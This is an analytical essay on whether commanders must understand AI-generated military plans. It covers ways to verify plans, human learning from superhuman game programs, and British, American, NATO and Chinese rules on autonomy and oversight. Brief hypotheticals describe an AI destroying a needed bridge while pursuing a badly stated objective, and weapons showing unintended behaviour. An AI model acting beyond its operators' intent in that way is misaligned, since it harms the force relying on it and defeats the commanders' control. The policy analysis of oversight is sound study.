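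A thought experiment shows how much depends on this background knowledge. Suppose an amateur estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move in each position, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Move by move, the amateur will find both programs equally surprising, so a staff that knew only how strange the moves were couldn't tell which program it had. But Deep Blue will beat strong players, and the random program will lose to them. When Deep Blue makes an odd move, it is probably better than it looks, whereas the random program's odd moves are probably as bad as they look.

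Some readers doubted that predicting results without predicting the actions that lead to them has anything to do with intelligence. *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* includes the objection that nobody can predict a single coin toss, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. Another reader gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. The room's temperature is predictable, but when the heating comes on is not, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

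The thermostat example makes the idea less mysterious, and it fits many military machines, such as a missile-defence gun. Engineers can predict what a thermostat will achieve because they know how it works, and people can predict what Kasparov will achieve because he has a long record of winning. But a commander with a novel campaign plan may have neither kind of evidence about what the plan will achieve.

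Commanders also need to know what a system will *not* do on its way to the result. A passenger can reasonably object if a friend gets them there on time by driving along the pavement. A beginner who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still be certain that it won't move a bishop like a knight. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes how engineers in safety-critical fields begin with invariants, properties that must always hold, such as a pilot's control always producing the right movement of the aircraft's control surfaces. If a vehicle reliably stays inside a marked area, its operators know something vital about it even if they can't guess its route.

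### Finding an answer and checking one

"We could not have found this" and "we cannot understand this" are different claims. For some problems the difference is enormous.

Suppose an air staff has ten aircraft and ten targets, and must assign each aircraft a different target. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible pairings. An officer who worked out the cost of one pairing per second, without sleep, would need exactly six weeks to check them all. A program can find the lowest-cost pairing almost at once. It can also supply 20 numbers that let the officer prove, with about an hour of simple arithmetic, that no other pairing has a lower cost. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem, and the 20 numbers are a dual solution.

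A case with three aircraft is small enough to work out in full. The table shows how many tonnes of fuel each aircraft would burn if assigned to each target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Aircraft B | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Aircraft C | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Most people would start by sending A to target 1, the lowest entry in the table. The total is then 24 tonnes, however they assign the other two aircraft. The program proposes sending A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3, for a total of 6 + 5 + 10 = 21 tonnes. As proof, it gives each aircraft and each target a number: 3 for A, 4 for B, 4 for C, 1 for target 1, 3 for target 2 and 6 for target 3.

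The officer adds each aircraft's number to each target's number and checks that the sum is never more than the fuel cost.

| | Target 1 (1) | Target 2 (3) | Target 3 (6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft A (3) | 4 ≤ 4 | 6 ≤ 6 | 9 ≤ 9 |
| Aircraft B (4) | 5 ≤ 5 | 7 ≤ 10 | 10 ≤ 12 |
| Aircraft C (4) | 5 ≤ 7 | 7 ≤ 8 | 10 ≤ 10 |

All nine inequalities hold. Any complete pairing uses every aircraft once and every target once, so its cost must be at least the sum of all six numbers, which is 3 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 21. The program's pairing costs exactly 21, so the officer has proved that it is optimal without checking the other five pairings.

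In general, call the aircraft numbers *u*, the target numbers *v* and the costs *c*. If *uᵢ* + *vⱼ* ≤ *cᵢⱼ* for every aircraft *i* and target *j*, then every complete pairing costs at least the sum of all the *u*s and *v*s. For ten aircraft and ten targets, the proof needs 20 numbers and 100 inequalities. With a hundred of each, the number of complete pairings has 158 digits, but the proof needs only 200 numbers and 10,000 inequalities. Checking them by hand would take a person about a week, but a second team could write a program to do it in an afternoon.

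The six numbers prove that the plan burns the least fuel, but they don't quite show why. It burns the least because A can switch from target 1 to target 2 for only two extra tonnes, while B would burn at least five extra tonnes if it lost target 1. An officer who hears this knows why the nearest aircraft shouldn't take the nearest target, and can use the same idea in later plans.

Hill and Blair compare a machine's account of its own reasoning to the story of Santa Claus, which gives children a satisfying but false explanation of where their presents came from. They are right that a plausible explanation of a system's inner workings may be false, and that a commander may be unable to tell. But the six numbers prove the result without describing how the program found the pairing, and would do so equally well if a clerk had guessed it. Staff who can check the justification for a plan don't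 need to know how the machine arrived at it.

The proof depends on the fuel figures. If somebody has entered the wrong distance to target 3, the sums will still work out, but the plan may be wrong. The proof also requires that the fuel needed for each pairing not depend on the rest of the plan. When two aircraft share a tanker, or one jams radars for another, it does depend on the rest of the plan, and a list of 20 numbers may no longer be enough. An expert at the War College conference that Breaking Defense covered said that, for harder problems of this kind, a program could prove its plan was the best, but the proof would be a search tree too big for any human to look through.

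Military staffs usually need only a plan that works and is better than their own, and they can check that a plan meets both conditions without knowing whether an even better one exists.

### When the enemy answers back

Planning an attack differs from scheduling trucks over a bridge because the enemy responds. If each side has 30 options at every move, there are 30⁶ = 729 million possible lines of play over six moves, three by each side.

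A proof that a plan succeeds needs far fewer lines, because it has to cover every enemy move but only one reply to each. For a plan that looks ahead three moves by each side, that is 30³ = 27,000 lines. To read them all in two days, a staff would have to read one every six seconds without a break. If the plan looks ahead six moves by each side, the proof has 729 million lines. Unlike a chess line that ends in checkmate, a line in a military plan ends in a situation that somebody has to evaluate, such as "the enemy's second brigade is short of ammunition".

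The staff could ask about selected lines of a plan. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, recommends something similar in an article for the Modern War Institute. He quotes a soldier who said that if he told his commander to accept a plan because the computer recommended it, "I'm gonna get punched in the face." Hawkins suggests letting staffs query a plan, or build it with the machine in several rounds.

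Queries are a good way to find gross errors. If one line in a hundred contains a blunder, a random sample of 300 lines has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the enemy doesn't choose its moves at random, so even one bad line in 27,000 can lose a battle if the enemy finds it.

A short proof can sometimes show that a strategy will beat a thinking opponent. In one old puzzle, two players take turns placing identical coins on a round table without overlapping, and the first who has no room loses. The player who starts can always win by placing a coin exactly in the centre, then answering each of the opponent's coins with one directly opposite. This works against every possible reply because whenever the opponent finds room for a coin, there is also room on the other side.

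Military plans can have reasons of this kind. If an enemy's tanks can cross a river only at one bridge, holding that bridge defeats every plan that requires them to cross. But a good plan may not have such a reason.

### What people have learned from stronger machines

Experiments can partly answer whether people can grasp solutions they would not have found. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to play a game in which they chose ten moves through a network. Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because the losing links led to the ones worth 400. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered it.

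In another 15 groups, the researchers placed three trained programs in the first of five generations. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five earlier players, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves. They didn't know whether they had picked a human or a machine, but 90% of the first learners picked a machine. In nine of the 15 groups, the strategy survived among human players in every later generation, while in the other six, people learned it but later generations lost it. When asked to describe their strategy in writing, around 30% to 50% of players in each later generation mentioned taking losses deliberately.

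So people can adopt, and often explain, a strategy that almost none of them would have found. The experiment made this easier, though, because the strategy can be stated in one sentence and participants could tell from the scores whom to copy. Military planners have no comparable scores for campaign plans before a war.

Brinkmann and colleagues also give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but hasn't yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Biologists can still use its predictions because they can compare them with shapes measured in a laboratory.

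Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set a harder test: they tried to teach concepts from AlphaZero's network to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. To find these concepts, they looked for patterns of activity in the network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

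The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them an explanation in words. All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened the black king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had missed this idea, but it can be explained in two sentences.

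These results are encouraging but fragile, and they show only that some superhuman knowledge can be taught, not how much. The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They admit that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for stranger moves. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's. The test for teachability also eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts, so the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned easily.

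Other evidence from games suggests that machine reasoning is not wholly alien. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human Go players have improved since AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol by moving away from traditional strategies.

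None of this happened in real time, so it doesn't refute Hill and Blair's claim about immediate comprehension. But armies spend most of their time preparing for war, and a force that trains with its planning software for years can learn the ideas that recur in the software's plans, as Go players did. It can't learn in advance an idea that makes sense only at one particular place and time.

### Does accuracy cost interpretability?

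Another argument for the conflict rests on many researchers' belief that a model simple enough for people to read will be less accurate than one that isn't. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) gives the basic reason, which is that a neural network can approximate a far wider range of relationships in data than a simple model can. A small decision tree, for example, sorts cases with a few yes-or-no questions and misses any relationship those questions can't capture.

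According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that specialists can generally build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one, and that in many settings they should do so instead of trying to explain a black box afterwards. The main drawback is the expert work needed to build such a model. The same source notes that some particle physicists disagree and expect a general trade-off between performance and interpretability.

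*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) supports Rudin's position. Its argument rests on the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that predict the same data about equally well. When this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. The paper cites the work of Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac. His models performed the same on test data whether they used 27 characteristics of a borrower or 36. Models that added up a separate effect for each characteristic did better than black boxes, possibly because their mistakes were easier to find and fix.

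Credit scoring may suit simple models unusually well. Two borrowers with identical records can behave differently, so even the most sophisticated model soon reaches the limit of what it can learn from those records. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and McTavish, 2026) acknowledges that a well-built single decision tree can match complex models in some settings, but mainly in noisy ones like this. In other settings, according to the paper, combinations of many trees are often more accurate and harder to understand.

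*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a comparison in which the best black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable model had an AUC of 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the interpretable model got 10% of these rankings wrong instead of 8.3%, or about a fifth more. That increase may well be acceptable for predicting which truck engines will fail, but it may not be for distinguishing ambulances from armoured vehicles.

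Heile and colleagues offer a compromise, a chain of small decision trees. Each tree decides most of the cases it receives and passes the rest to the next, and the last few go to a black box. The method matches the accuracy of complex models while one or a few readable trees handle most cases. An operator could at least see which cases the black box had decided, but those would tend to be the hard ones, where a machine is most likely to contribute something new.

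*Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of the trade-off contentious and gives the lack of an objective measure of interpretability as one reason the dispute continues. Military planning poses a further problem because most of this research is about classification, where people have past cases with known answers. Nobody has a large archive of campaign plans labelled by whether each was the right one.

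The answer also depends on whether people want to understand the machine or its plan. A black box can produce an aircraft pairing that a lieutenant can check with pencil and paper. Thompson's chess program was a completely readable table, but its moves baffled masters. Armed forces that insist on readable models may therefore lose some accuracy and still not get plans their staffs can follow.

Kroll goes further than Rudin and calls inscrutability a choice. He argues that people can always understand a system through its goals and design, or through its inputs and outcomes, and that deploying one without that understanding is malpractice. This is a good standard for deciding whether to buy a planning system, but it is less helpful to a commander using one, who may know exactly what the system is designed to do and still not know whether today's plan leaves out the fuel convoy.

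### Where the argument holds

For logistics, the argument mostly fails. Some transport problems have short proofs like the one for the three aircraft, and for the rest a staff can check that a plan is workable and cheaper than its own. A plan can also be bewildering in detail but simple in principle. Amazon puts goods on whatever warehouse shelf is free, so towels sit next to ketchup and laptops, and its software works out a route to collect each order. Breaking Defense cites this as an alien solution that no human mind could keep track of, but the principle is simply that the computer records where everything is, so nobody has to waste space keeping similar things together. The danger for an army would be that it couldn't find its ammunition if it lost the computer.

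Air tasking is a mixed case. Pairing aircraft with targets is close to the worked example, but when aircraft share tankers and jamming, there may be no short proof that a plan is the best. Officers can still check fuel, timing and weapons, but they can't use arithmetic to verify the plan's assumption about what enemy air defences will do once the first aircraft arrives. They can at least argue about that assumption if the software states it.

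In tactical manoeuvre, a machine that outperforms its operators is beyond the understanding of the crew during the fight, because they have only seconds to act and can't examine thousands of enemy replies. The force as a whole can still learn to understand it, because the same kinds of engagement recur and instructors can replay recordings and turn surprising moves into lessons. Pilots disliked the risk in the AlphaDogfight winner's head-on attacks, but they had no difficulty seeing what the attacks achieved.

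The argument would be most serious for campaign strategy, where advice cannot be proved correct and even the outcome may not show whether it was good. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed. The usual grounds for trusting a system, such as good data and validated models, are less helpful for plans and estimates of enemy intent than for logistics or maintenance. But the evidence that machines have superhuman judgement is also weakest for campaign strategy.

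Grant's march relied on a few large claims, including that his army could feed itself from the countryside, and Sherman could have examined them one at a time. A staff could do the same with a machine's plan if it relied on a few claims about roads, supplies and the enemy's reserves. But if a plan's advantage came from thousands of small effects, none of them decisive, the staff might check every claim it could think of and still not know why the plan should work.

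## What do military doctrine and policy require operators to understand?

The main British and American policies require people to know a system well enough to use it responsibly, and rely on testing for further assurance. None requires a commander to understand why a machine's plan should work before acting on it. Relying on testing makes sense for a weapon that will do the same job thousands of times, but it is less helpful to a staff with a single campaign plan, because nobody can try the plan out beforehand in the war it was made for.

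### The British definition of autonomy

For years the UK Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". The definition did not cover what the system's operator had to understand. JDP 0-30.2, a 2017 doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft that the ministry has since withdrawn, added that such an aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, although its individual actions might not be. An officer could therefore give the aircraft a purpose, much as under mission command, and count on the result without knowing in advance how the aircraft would achieve it.

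Article 36, in *Shifting definitions* (2018), objected that no machine would meet this standard in the foreseeable future, so the ministry could declare that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons without limiting what it built. A drone that searches an area for anything shaped like a tank and attacks what it finds would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It would not be one under the British definition, because recognising a tank doesn't involve understanding why the commander wants tanks destroyed. A House of Lords committee on AI called for a definition the same as, or similar to, the one used by the rest of the world. Members of parliament also pressed the responsible minister several times, but the government refused to change its definition.

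The critics were right that the definition made the ministry's promise nearly empty. But the definition is a good test of when to let a machine choose its own means, because a system that understood higher-level intent would not destroy a bridge that its own army needed the next day.

In 2018 the ministry loosened its position in a concept note on human-machine teaming, JCN 1/18. An annex distinguished three uses of the word "autonomy". In technical discussions, even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous. In ethics and law, the word implied agency, which the ministry thought no machine would have for the foreseeable future. The annex recommended treating autonomy as relative, based on how far a system can accomplish a particular task, so that planners could balance machine operation against human control. Article 36 welcomed the shift but saw it as subtle, since the old definition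 stayed in place.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) contains a newer definition. The machine must act on "high-level goal-setting provided by human operators" and choose a course of action from several alternatives, but it no longer has to understand intent. Overall activity now "may be" predictable, where the older doctrine had "will be". This change of verb is weak evidence of a change in policy, but the new wording is more realistic. The ministry also warns in the document that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour from AI, even in the conditions it was designed for.

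### What JSP 936 requires

JSP 936 is the Ministry of Defence's rulebook for everyone who buys, builds, tests or uses AI for the British armed forces. It implements a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which set out five ethical principles. One of these principles, understanding, requires that the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and that designers build ways to provide this understanding into the system.

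How much a person should understand about a system depends on their job. A project team must identify each group that deals with the system, analyse what the group does with it, and work out how much its members need to understand to do that responsibly. If security or intellectual property rights prevent full visibility of the system, the team should find another way to help people understand it well enough.

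The ministry accepts that explaining how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision may be difficult or impossible, and it adds, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." When there is no explanation, people have to rely on testing to find out how often a system fails and how badly, then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

This argument works well for a sensor that has classified 50,000 vehicles in trials, but less well for a planning system that recommends one extraordinary march. A good record in exercises would give the commander some reason to trust the system, but the commander still wouldn't know whether this plan was one of its failures. Tests also tend to cover situations the testers anticipated, and a novel solution may depend on one they didn't.

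JSP 936 leaves a lot of room for surprising actions. The ministry counts a system as reliable if it meets its intended outcomes within acceptable performance limits, even if its outputs are not entirely predictable. But the project team must set bounds on its behaviour, which may restrict where or when it operates, or what it does. For example, if a system's task is to stop enemy vehicles, the team could forbid it to strike bridges. Within its bounds, the system could use any method it found. This rule would protect bridges only if someone thought of them beforehand.

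When AI replaces an existing method, a project may also aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent". This is a sensible minimum, but an overall figure can fail to show new kinds of mistakes. Suppose human planners choose a poor route in one plan out of ten, while software does so in one out of twenty but occasionally leaves out fuel. The software does better overall, but the staff are not used to checking for missing fuel.

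JSP 936 explicitly covers software that develops courses of action, plans logistics or suggests tactics. When such software gives advice, projects should identify other sources of information and where those came from, so that people can judge how much the AI is influencing a decision. Comparing sources is better at catching bad plans than at recognising good but unusual ones. If a plan relies on a wrong fuel figure, another source will often reveal the error. But every other source might suggest that a plan like Grant's march to Vicksburg was reckless, as Sherman thought it was.

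### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then US deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its purpose, according to an early summary by the Federation of American Scientists, was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the current version keeps that purpose. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who directed its office for emerging capabilities, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

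*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current Department of Defense directive, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander may therefore exercise the required judgement hours before the weapon fires, when deciding where and when to release it. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three again before it enters service, unless it falls into an exempt category, such as supervised defences that protect ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

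Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to find and destroy air-defence radars in a valley within 30 minutes. The operator doesn't need to be able to predict its search pattern, but the weapon must not search the next valley, even if the enemy switches off every radar and the time runs out. The commander can predict the result reasonably well, but can predict the weapon's actions only to the extent that they will stay within the set area and time. Such limits work best for tasks with clear boundaries, so they are less suited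 to a campaign plan, which has few.

The directive also requires appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that these personnel must be able to explain the technology, not that the weapon must explain itself to them. The directive doesn't specify which personnel are relevant, so an engineer's explanation might be enough. The operator's interface has to be understandable in a more modest sense, by clearly showing what the operator must do and what the system will do. Lift passengers, for example, know which button to press and where the lift will take them, though few could say how the order of its stops is determined.

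A principle called traceability sets a similar standard for all the department's AI. Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how to operate it, and the methods and data sources must be auditable. The directive comes closest to a rule about a weapon's users when it requires training to ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy, including when an enemy interferes with it. An operator could meet this standard by knowing that a seeker confuses buses with missile launchers in rain, without knowing why. Wood considers that level of understanding enough for a simple weapon.

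If a weapon finds a method that nobody expected, the response depends on whether testers call it *unanticipated* or *unintended*. The directive calls for testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, but does not tell them to eliminate it. Such behaviour arises from the parts of a system working together, without anyone having planned it. The requirements for unintended behaviour are stricter, because people must be able to shut down a system that shows it, and engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct it.

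The AlphaDogfight winner's head-on gun attacks, which risked a collision, show how hard it can be to decide whether behaviour is unintended. The directive defines an unintended *engagement* as force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Shooting down the intended aircraft in an odd way doesn't meet that definition, but a test pilot could reasonably regard a near-collision as unintended behaviour. The directive leaves this decision to people who know the weapon, so they can keep useful tactics that nobody expected, but a cautious tester can also remove them.

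### Software that only gives advice

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. It covers a small armed drone that picks its own targets, but not a program that recommends a campaign plan, even if the plan would send thousands of soldiers into battle. The British rules cover both the drone and the program.

This boundary is harder to maintain because software now does much of the work that leads to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. It proposes changing the definition and revising regulation, doctrine and training to match. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to rewriting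 them completely.

Extending the directive would bring more testing and senior review to targeting software, and its training rule would entitle intelligence officers to know the software's limits. It would do little for the planning staff, because the dilemma is about a particular plan, and reviewers who approve a planning program can't approve in advance every plan it will propose.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

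In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the new text, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but future forces will have "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war and the advances of adversaries may even require completely autonomous systems.

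The doctrine also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area and for obeying the law of war. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them.

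These warnings are hard to reconcile with the reasons for using AI. The doctrine values algorithms because they can take in intelligence "at a scale and speed far exceeding human capacity". A person monitoring such a system can't redo its analysis, so they have to monitor it in other ways, such as stopping strikes outside an agreed area or checking a sample of targets. The passages Bloomberg quoted don't specify what the person should watch for, so "human oversight" could mean an analyst who examines the evidence behind each target or an officer who watches 40 symbols on a screen and has the authority to halt them.

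Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help with this. A program might compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. If the coordinates of an alleged command post match a building labeled as a school, an officer can understand the problem even if nobody can reconstruct how the targeting program chose the building. This is useful because checking a target is easier than finding one, though the check would miss a school that no public map shows.

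A Pentagon official responded to the report by saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is about the department's practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require that practice, and the new doctrine describes a future in which the human monitors actions that the machine started.

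### The June memorandum and the overdue directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it afterwards. The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI in national security, and it requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

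A system is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some it wasn't intended for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it. None of these four properties requires anyone to understand why a system produced an output. AlphaGo's developers could set its objective and stop it at any time, but that didn't help Go masters understand move 37.

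The definition of steerability lets the machine find its own means, so it allows for novel solutions. But a system that destroys the bridge while pursuing a badly stated objective also fully meets the definition.

The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations for national security staff. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Operators who can't follow a system's reasoning have to rely on their experience of what it does, which becomes unreliable if a supplier quietly replaces the model. But the second provision doesn't require the government to tell operators about changes it approves.

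The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December 2026, no updated directive has appeared in public, and there is no reliable report that the Pentagon has issued one. One may exist, since two months passed before the public learned of the targeting doctrine. Until one appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the American rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego had already questioned the timetable in a June letter, doubting that the government had sufficiently analysed the risks to American troops (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons. He was also concerned about targeting recommendations, which the current directive doesn't cover when they come from software that isn't part of a weapon. He warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded system to make allies restrict American access to their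 bases or airspace.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI. The framework could help testers compare models, but military staff would still need a way to judge a model's proposals.

### NATO and China

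NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The principle on explainability and traceability calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", supported by review methods and procedures. Another calls for them to be reliable within well-defined uses. Like the British and Americans, NATO leaves others to decide how much understanding is appropriate. The UK Ministry of Defence says its own principles align closely with NATO's and that a NATO board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

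NATO's definition of autonomy, which JSP 936 quotes, leaves more room for invention than the British one. Under NATO's definition, an autonomous system responds to uncertain situations by "independently composing and selecting" courses of action to accomplish its goals, while under the British definition it decides between alternatives. A system that composes its own courses of action might find one the staff had not considered, but its options would also be unchecked.

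China's best-known official statement on unpredictable weapons is a working paper it submitted to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018. The paper listed five characteristics of the weapons under discussion: lethality, the absence of human control during the whole task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to learn from the environment and expand its own functions in ways that exceed human expectations. On this view, exceeding human expectations is part of what makes a weapon objectionable. But if the definition requires all five characteristics, it excludes nearly everything an army would want to use, since few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop. Article 36's complaint about the old British definition applies here too.

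Chinese military writers have also been drawn to AI that can exceed human ability. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese armed forces, reported in 2017 that their strategists saw AlphaGo's victory as a sign of what AI could contribute to command. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human thinking can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. That argument concerns speed and doesn't address whether an officer with time to think should act on a plan he can't follow. China seems to have no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that would settle what operators must know, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether Chinese commanders would accept opaque advice more readily than American ones.

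### Results, actions and reasons

| Text | Predictable results | Predictable actions | Understandable reasons | Room for novel solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old British definition | Yes, for overall activity | No | Not mentioned for operators | Wide, if the machine understands intent |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, within performance limits | Only within set bounds | As far as each group needs; not for every output | Wide inside the bounds |
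| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, against an enemy who adapts | Only limits on time, area and the like | For the technology and its limits; not for every choice | Some, in how a weapon attacks an intended target |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026), as quoted by Bloomberg | Commanders answer for effects | No | No | Wide, since AI may initiate actions |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes | No, but people must be able to monitor and correct | No | Wide, within given objectives |
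| NATO's principles (2021) | Yes, within defined uses | No | "Appropriately" | Wide, under NATO's definition of autonomy |
| China's working paper (2018) | Not a requirement | Treats learning beyond expectations as a danger | Not mentioned | Narrow for weapons that learn in the field |

Western policies don't require an AI's actions to be predictable, and with good reason, since such a rule would exclude every plan the staff hadn't thought of. Requiring predictable results is more reasonable, and limits can rule out the worst actions without dictating the rest.

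British, American and NATO policies all use the word "appropriate" for the understanding they require. The word is flexible enough to suit both a missile-defence crew and a headquarters with two days to study a plan, but its weakness is that it sets no minimum. One official could require a planning system to list the assumptions behind each plan, another could settle for a training course on the same system, and both could claim to have followed the policy. A policy could set a minimum for planning software without covering the model's inner workings. For example, it could require every proposed plan to state the fuel, routes and enemy reactions it depends on, in a form that a staff officer can check. This would exclude few good plans, although it wouldn't help with a plan whose advantage comes from thousands of small effects.

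### Whether the Pentagon follows its own rules

Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in weapons to be consistent with the implementation plan for the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon carries out that policy. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

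The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and for tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the policy's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so these answers can't show how common the problem is. But when people can't follow a system's reasons and rely on its performance instead, somebody has to keep measuring that performance.

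Outsiders also cannot easily check how well the weapons review works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon because its operators couldn't understand it.

The number of such systems is likely to grow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. Under a memo of 30 November, described in Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon will send the president its choice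 of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission focuses on building cheap unmanned systems quickly, adapting them and "winning the cost exchange".

According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may require legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with authority over its own operational testing. Testers inside the command would be close to the units that use the machines, but they would also work for an organisation whose mission is to field machines fast. The Army has ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and obstacle-breaching equipment, and aims to field them by fiscal year 2028.

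Project Agincourt's leaders base their trust in a machine on its performance. In a letter of 19 October, they wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it drops, and that no system would count as ready on paper (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). This standard requires predictable results. It also leaves more room for novel solutions than a panel of experts would, because a strange tactic that wins exercises stays in the competition even if it looks reckless.

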